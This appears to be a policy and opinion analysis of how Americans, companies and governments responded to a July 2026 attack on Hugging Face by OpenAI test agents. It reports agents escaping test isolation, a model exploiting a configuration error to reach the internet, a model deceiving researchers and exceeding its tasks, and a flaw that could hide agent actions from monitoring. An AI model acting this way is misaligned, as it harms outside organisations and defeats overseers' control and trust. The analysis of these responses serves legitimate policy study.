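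Fear that AI would cause human extinction was widespread but seemed to have little influence on people's politics. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two issues.

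The headline's "don't care" is an overstatement. A voter might think extinction is likely but a long way off, or think politicians can't do anything about it. Some people also tell pollsters that extinction is likely when they have hardly thought about it.

The best baseline is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel study that surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, with 1,241 people answering both times. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years hardly changed, at 42% and then 40%. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI was also fairly steady, at 65% and then 68%.

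The share of people opposed to new data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI, in their own area did rise, from 49% to 61%. That is a very large shift for four months, and it happened without a disaster. The second survey ended the day before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, so news of their role cannot explain the change.

### An evening at Harvard

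Argument alone can also change what people think, at least briefly. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

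About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous survey before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The median overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. If a few people whose answers were near the median move up one range, the median rises by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

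Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Newcomers had the most to learn, which may explain the difference, but they may also have been the easiest to impress.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement when they arrived, so they were not typical of the public. Some may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. There was no comparison group. There was also no later survey, so the change could have worn off within days. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two people who analysed the results. Still, no AI accident happened during the talk, so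 the change came from what Soares or Kestin said, or from the experience of hearing it in that room.

### The attack and the warnings that followed

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and they were supposed to stay isolated from the outside world and from each other. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

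In debates about the dangers of AI, a "warning shot" is an incident that raises concern about a larger danger while there is still time to act. The attack was an obvious candidate, but the public learned about it in stages. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published the fullest accounts on 26 August.

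AI company staff published a new warning in a letter on 28 July. In the second week of September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to control the pace of AI development. Anyone surveyed in late September could therefore have been reacting to the attack, the detailed reports, the resignation or the essay.

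The attack killed nobody and produced no pictures like those of oil-covered otters after the Exxon Valdez spill. It supported warnings of extinction much less directly than warnings that AI agents might escape control and harm outsiders.

### What changed in the focus groups

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to comparing a warning with an event. It describes two rounds of focus groups on AI risk, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they react to each part.

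The script argued for safety rules, starting with current problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, and leading up to the danger of a catastrophe. In July, it cited warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Amodei as the reason to take a catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible scaremongering. Many were horrified, and several mentioned films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

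Most of the participants had never heard of the attack, although Hugging Face had disclosed it at least four weeks earlier, so it was not a salient event for them until the moderator described it. An incident that shocks people who follow AI closely may therefore have little effect on public opinion unless somebody explains it, and the explanation can still have an effect long after the incident.

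General suspicion of business doesn't explain why the executives' warnings worked less well on conservatives. Gallup found that Republicans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly more than other Americans did, even after their trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year. Perhaps the conservatives objected to these three men in particular, or thought that a company leader who really feared a catastrophe would stop building the technology.

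The two rounds are a weak test of the attack's effect. Engagious did not randomly assign participants to the scripts, focus groups are small, and it reports no group sizes or dial scores. It also changed other parts of the script. The July version included a claim that AI was making people dumber, which did not impress participants who used AI themselves. In August, Engagious replaced this with a claim that AI was dehumanising, which did much better. It also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which might have disarmed sceptics and could have prompted some of the references to films.

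News that came out between the rounds may also have made participants more receptive, even if they had not heard of Hugging Face. A proper experiment would randomly assign a few hundred people to four scripts: one with the executives' warnings, one with the attack, one with both and one with neither. The script with both would be the most interesting, because it could test whether an example of a danger makes people think better of those who had warned of it. The August groups heard about the attack instead of the warnings, so their reaction shows only that an example can make a danger seem real.

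Participants in the July round supported the six policies that Engagious proposed whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The policies included requiring companies to report incidents and to have a way of shutting an AI system down. In both rounds, conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general. A politician who wants one of these rules may therefore not need to convince voters that AI could end humanity.

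### The polls after the attack

Only polls that repeat the same questions can show whether the country as a whole changed its mind, though focus groups can show how people react to an account of the attack. In two Reuters/Ipsos polls taken a month apart, each with a margin of error of 3 points, the share of Americans who saw AI's effect as negative went from 36% to 39%. The margin of error for the difference is about 4.2 points (the square root of 3² + 3²), so the real change could have been between a fall of about 1 point and a rise of about 7.

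We should expect a small change in public opinion if few people had heard of the attack. For example, if 40% of Americans had heard of it and it turned one in ten of them against AI, the share of Americans opposed to AI would rise by 4 percentage points, which two ordinary polls could easily miss.

Several polls in September and October recorded high levels of concern:

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Result |
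|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% think AI is developing too quickly |
| Quinnipiac | September | 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
| Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post | 9–13 October | 17% call AI extremely bad for society, 2% extremely good |

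The CBS result comes from *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), which also reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The AP-NORC figure, based on 2,140 adults, comes from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The last two rows come from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026).

Quinnipiac's 73% is not directly comparable with the 45% in YouGov's April poll. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", while YouGov asked whether they were concerned that it "will cause" the end of the human race, and it is easier to be concerned about the first. YouGov also let people answer "not sure", and 18% did. Without them, the April figure would be 55%. In addition, YouGov surveys people who have signed up to take part, a method that Roser thinks can produce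 badly biased results. He cites a poll of this kind in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

Polls from the same month can differ by more than any plausible effect of the attack. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September survey in which half of 1,502 registered voters thought AI was moving too fast. An AP-NORC poll later that month put the figure at 64% of adults. Differences in question wording and in who was surveyed could easily account for the 14-point gap, although Amodei's essay and OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training also came around this time.

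A survey published after the attack may have been conducted before it. Pew published a survey on 16 September 2026 in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and only 9% were more excited than concerned, but it had interviewed people in the last week of June. Of the five main surveys that Roser compares, only the October one by Ipsos took place after the attack. The other four show how negative Americans already were before it.

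YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports on the Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, contains the clearest claim that concern rose after the attack. The poll began six days after Amodei's essay and less than two weeks after the week in which Coxon resigned. If concern rose quickly that month, the warnings explain it at least as well as an attack two months earlier, although the attack may have made people more willing to listen to them.

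Democrats were also somewhat more worried about AI than Republicans before the attack, so the party gap in that poll doesn't show that the attack persuaded Democrats but not Republicans. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In April, YouGov found that 51% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans expected AI's effects on society to be negative.

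### Jobs, data centres and the attack

Worry about jobs is more likely than the attack to have caused the long decline in opinion of AI, because it rose before the attack. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in the year to May 2026. The share of the same group who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11 points, more than in any other age group. Young people were starting their careers while employers were talking about replacing junior staff with AI, so it makes sense that both shares rose together.

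The match between age groups is not perfect. Among people aged 45 to 59, expectations of job losses rose by 9 points, but their overall view of AI changed less. People who already dislike AI may also be more likely to believe it will destroy jobs. In May, CBS News (2026) found that most Americans, younger and older, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so by then the belief was too common to distinguish AI's critics from everyone else.

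People also had many complaints about AI besides jobs. When Annenberg asked how AI would affect particular areas of life, people were most pessimistic about privacy, where 69% expected a negative effect and 6% a positive one, followed by children's safety online and then employment. Data centres bothered people for reasons unrelated to rogue agents, such as household electricity bills, which 38% expected AI to affect negatively.

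By late September, people seemed to have both these worries and a fear of losing control of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on both. The attack may have strengthened the demand for human control, but AP-NORC had no comparable figure from before July to show whether it did.

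There is even less evidence on whether the attack raised the credibility of AI experts. These polls covered attitudes to AI, companies and politicians, but not whether people had more faith in the researchers who signed the 2023 letters. People may have become more afraid of AI without thinking any better of those researchers. For example, most members of the August focus groups learned of the attack from a script that left out the earlier warnings.

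### Whether the change has lasted

The latest of these polls ended on 13 October, three months after the attack, so it is too early to compare any effect with the slow decline in flood insurance take-up after a flood. Concern about AI can drop considerably within two years, as it did after spring 2023, when it fell 10 points on YouGov's extinction question. However, the public heard few reports of serious AI incidents in that period, and more incidents after the July attack could keep reminding people of it.

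The attack may have done little to make AI a higher priority for voters. Gold reports that in September, two months after the attack and in the same month as Amodei's essay, voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who had made AI safety a large part of his campaign for Congress, so its sponsors probably would not have welcomed this result. The ranking resembles the June finding that only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, though the two surveys used different lists of issues.

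Annenberg could get a much better answer by surveying its panel again. More than 1,200 members answered its questions in the winter and again in the early summer, almost entirely before the attack became news. Annenberg could repeat those questions, ask whether members had heard of the attack or the warnings that followed, and compare those who had with those who had not.

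## What companies and governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

Companies and politicians began responding to the July attack within days, before any poll could show whether it had changed public opinion. People who worry about AI had argued for years about whether an incident like this would lead to strong rules.

### The dispute over warning shots

Many of the researchers who first worried about AI expected no warning shot. They thought a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to take control, so the first clear sign of trouble would come too late. Later systems weakened this argument, because companies replace their models often, and a model with aims of its own might act clumsily before it is replaced. Models are also much better at some tasks than at others, so one could overestimate its abilities, try something drastic and fail in public.

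Those who hope for such a failure argue that governments seldom regulate a danger that exists only in forecasts. After an incident, experts can ask officials to respond to something that has already happened, which is an easier request. Before the attack, Dario Amodei had similarly written that much stronger action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. His September essay came after the attack and several incidents involving his company's models.

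One campaigner for a pause in AI development replies that people learn nothing from a disaster unless they already understand what it would mean. Suppose an AI system that runs intensive care equipment decides that some patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand of them. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. On this view, a warning shot works only if people already know that such an event would confirm the danger, recognise it quickly and know what to do about it.

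The August focus groups are partial evidence against this view. Most participants had never heard of the attack, but a short account of it impressed them, so an explanation can apparently come after the event. Someone still has to provide that explanation, though, and people who think the event was harmless will offer their own.

Even an incident that everyone understands can lead governments to take more risks. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, many Americans concluded that they were losing a race, and within a year Congress voted far more money for science education. Politicians could similarly treat an AI incident as proof that their country needs more powerful AI than its rivals.

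Others think no warning shot is needed. They point out that concern about AI grew quickly in early 2026 without a disaster. They add that politicians have a personal reason to act, because AI could kill them too, and that governments took the atomic bomb seriously before anyone had exploded one. The bomb is a poor example, because governments responded before 1945 by trying to build it, and proposals for international control came mostly after Hiroshima. The growth in concern is better supported, but much of it was about jobs and data centres, which a government could deal with without doing anything about rogue agents.

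### A test for warning shots

Researchers who want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI have proposed eight criteria for a successful warning shot. They graded possible pandemics, military uses of AI and attacks on critical infrastructure, but left rogue AI systems for later work. The July attack meets some of their criteria clearly and others only in part:

| Criterion | What it requires | The July attack |
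|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening | Met |
| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible | Apparently met |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Weak, with no deaths and no pictures |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Mixed, with three days of hacking but six weeks of disclosures |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people whose minds it should change | Met for most of the public |
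| Attribution | People see AI as the cause | Met, since OpenAI said its own agents were responsible |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Mixed |
| Response available | A suitable proposal exists and has well-placed supporters | Partly met |

Nobody disputes that AI agents carried out the attack, but people disagree about whether the agents were out of control. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (Reason, 2026) that, by most accounts, the system did what it had been directed to do. OpenAI had told its agents to look for ways to hack, but it had not told them to attack another company. People who see the attack as a badly run test will not take it as evidence for warnings about losing control of AI.

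The backlash was mixed because the attack also supports an argument for wider use of AI. Reason reported that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, responded to the attack by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

The requirement that an event be unexpected is compatible with the campaigner's claim that people must know beforehand what it would mean, though the two seem to conflict. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that experts are right about rogue agents. She gives an attack like July's a 20% chance of happening within a year if they are right and a 2% chance if they are wrong. Overall, she thinks an attack has a 3.8% chance of happening, so it surprises her when it does. But because it was ten times as likely if the experts are right, she should now think there is a 53% chance that they are.

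The researchers concluded that governments should act without waiting for a warning shot, because one that produces an adequate response may never come. Their list of criteria makes success look unlikely partly because it is long. If an event had a 70% chance of meeting each of eight independent criteria, it would have only a 6% chance of meeting them all. An event can also succeed without meeting every criterion, as the ozone hole did before scientists had agreed on its cause. The backlash criterion is hard to judge before the response is known, so people who apply the list afterwards may just be describing what happened.

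### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 18 August, OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the slowdown to an unreleased model's escape from its test environment and reported that the company was moving resources to safety. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

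OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had cut off the models' internet access. The company had also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found.

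On 22 October METR and Redwood Research described several other weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not checked the patches. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

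On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. A month later it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

The companies paused in direct response to incidents, and each decided for itself when to resume. The idea of pausing was much older, but the pause proposed in the March 2023 letter was at least six months long. One of OpenAI's pauses lasted about two weeks and the other at most eleven days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September.

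In late September OpenAI also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) summarised a report that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported a milder explanation from OpenAI, that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

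OpenAI could have made this decision for commercial reasons, without fearing a catastrophe, because few customers want an assistant that opens their apps without permission. The July attack may also have made OpenAI more cautious, since another incident so soon would have been hard to excuse. The delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks later and days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading.

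### Letting outsiders in

The companies also gave outside evaluators more access. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models over the previous year. In his September essay, Amodei promised to embed evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrowly defined redactions,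 but METR may object to them publicly.

Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could say, because they feared leaking trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

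On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise. It said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord of 29 September, which were weaker than what Altman had promised.

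CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI had already dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Other employees who share this suspicion may tell evaluators less, so evaluators who depend on frank conversations with staff may learn less than the formal terms suggest.

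The July attack was probably one cause of these agreements, but not the only one. Anthropic attributed its decision to the growing power of its models, its September pledge and the accord. CNBC traces Amodei's essay to researchers who had left Anthropic and spoken publicly about existential threats. The departures may have had more influence because they came soon after the attack.

### The power to stop a model

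On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu said the bill addressed "an advanced AI model that has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", according to Reuters' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers*.

The bill would require companies to keep the ability to restrict or shut down their own models, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The Homeland Security secretary could order a company to use that ability, but officials could not shut down a model themselves. An order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so a company might first have to block some users or disable one capability. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

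Two other bills would also give the government power to restrict AI development:

| Bill | What it would allow or require | When | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security secretary could order a company to limit or shut down a model | After a loss of control, or after unintended AI behaviour causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Introduced on 23 July |
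| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or use | When it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" | Grew out of a draft from June |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Companies would have to pause advanced AI development | At once, until a new safety agency exists | Introduced in September |

The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The bill also covers only models that a company offers to others. The July attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they broke into Hugging Face, but would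 still have to explain how the bill covers an unreleased model. Supporters could amend the bill to cover such attacks.

The FRONTIER Act is the best example of a proposal that was ready before the attack. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had published a draft of its forerunner, the Great American AI Act, in June. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the FRONTIER Act itself to June, but the bill was probably formally introduced after the attack, because its number, H.R. 9925, comes after the Kill Switch Act's H.R. 9917. The FRONTIER Act would also require companies to report incidents and undergo independent audits.

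The attack had done little to settle whether federal rules should replace state ones, and the sponsors later disagreed about it. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding certain duties. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter laws, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she might go ahead without Obernolte.

In the Senate, a warning may have had more effect than the attack. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites unnamed sources who said that Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill, in large part because Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. If the sources were right, this is one of the clearest signs that a warning about AI influenced powerful people in 2026. But the warning came two months after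 the attack, so nobody can tell whether the senators would have listened to Coxon in June.

### The White House and the inquiries

President Trump opposed binding rules, saying in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on 15 September that Congress had no consensus while he remained opposed. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost run out of time to act before the November elections.

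On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to keep internal controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Its main idea predated the accord, since METR was already reviewing companies' work and Amodei had made his pledge 17 days earlier.

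The accord still had some effect, because Anthropic and OpenAI both cited it when announcing their agreements with evaluators. But a voluntary promise can also lower expectations, and Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI was replacing Altman's pledge with the accord's weaker commitments.

Officials have opened two inquiries, which allow them to demand information but create no new rules. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened one into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. At the end of the month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an inquiry into several AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, which suggests the attack did not prompt it.

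### After the midterm elections

On 3 November the Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. The new Congress is due to meet in January 2027. According to Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But voters in the September poll had ranked AI last of 13 issues. Data centres may explain much of the difference, since voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them. Wiblin estimates in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that AI was only the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the result.

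Even with these majorities, Democrats cannot pass a safety law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks some narrower measures could win that much support, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and possibly kill switches. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* suggests attaching AI measures to bills that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill.

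By 1 December Congress had passed none of the three bills in the table. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before its term ended in January, but the bill was still in committee. So was a whistleblower bill introduced more than a year before the attack.

Members of Congress took smaller steps. House Democratic committee leaders asked five AI companies to voluntarily report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to assess the causes of future incidents and help Congress decide how to respond. If this works, members will have an expert account soon after the next incident, while people still disagree about its causes.

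Congress moved faster on other AI issues. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from paying for data centres' electricity. Leaders of both parties in the House supported new limits on chip exports to China after a scandal at the chip company Nvidia. Voters can see a data centre and an electricity bill, and members of both parties already wanted tougher export rules. Voters could not see a swarm of agents inside a company's test, and there was no existing demand from both parties for rules to address it.

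### States, Europe and China

The attack did not prompt the most binding American measure of July, an Illinois law on AI audits. The governor signed it on 6 July, five days before the attack began, so at least one state had adopted outside checks on AI companies while the danger was still mostly a forecast. If the governor had signed it three weeks later, people might well have attributed it to the attack.

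California's AI laws of September need the same caution. They are binding and came after the attack, but California legislators normally have to introduce bills by February, so most of these laws were probably proposed months earlier. The attack could have influenced late amendments or the governor's decision to sign, which is a smaller effect than inspiring a law. Measuring it would require comparing the bills as they stood at the start of July with the final versions.

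In the European Union, by contrast, the main legal change of July postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The law took effect on 27 July, two weeks after the attack, and gives companies until December 2027 or August 2028 to comply, depending on the kind of system. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, so the delay does not show that European governments had dismissed the attack. The postponed duties also mainly concern how organisations use AI, and would probably not have prevented an accident during a company's own testing. The same law added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery.

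On 25 September, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced that it would set up a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents and hold regular talks. The two governments had discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, but the case for an incident channel was more obvious after the summer of 2026. The channel does not limit what either country may build. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, by contrast, governments had adopted a binding duty to notify each other of nuclear accidents.

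### The case against new rules

Delangue's opinion carries unusual weight because his company was the victim. Reason quotes him as saying the attack proved that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* reported in August that he wanted companies to be required to disclose attacks by AI agents publicly, but did not support the Kill Switch Act. By September, according to Bolt's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026), he was arguing that existing hacking laws were probably sufficient.

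He also has interests to protect. Hugging Face hosts models that anyone can download, so broad rules on developers could harm its business, and it was in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators. These interests do not make him wrong about the law, but American hacking law generally applies to people who break into a computer intentionally, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed letting victims sue the companies that develop or operate such agents, which would fill some of this gap without giving any official the power to shut down a model.

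Reason magazine raises the concern that the Kill Switch Act is a hasty reaction to a single incident. Thierer told the magazine that the attack did not necessarily justify requiring a kill switch, and he doubts that officials could use a shutdown power quickly enough to stop an attack. The July attack lasted three days, and OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were responsible until a week after it ended, so a federal order would have come too late. The requirement that companies keep a way to shut a model down might have been more useful, since OpenAI could have used it without waiting for an order. Thierer also fears that companies would do only what the rules require, instead of competing to be safer. Any minimum standard carries that risk, but companies can still compete to exceed it, and the incidents of 2026 happened when companies were largely free to set their own standards.

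The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* puts more emphasis on the risk of abuse. A president who can shut down a model for safety reasons could also threaten a company whose model produces political content he dislikes. Cato wants judicial review of such orders and a clear threshold for issuing them. The paper cites a draft bill by Anthropic that defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

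A numerical threshold would make arbitrary orders harder to defend in court, but it would be difficult to apply to an incident like July's, which killed nobody. Officials would have to argue that the same behaviour could have caused a catastrophe in other circumstances, and people often disagree about that after a near miss. The Kill Switch Act avoids part of this problem by also listing kinds of behaviour, such as sabotaging a shutdown command or hiding from monitoring. Officials could then act before anyone was hurt, but they would have to judge what a model had been trying to do.
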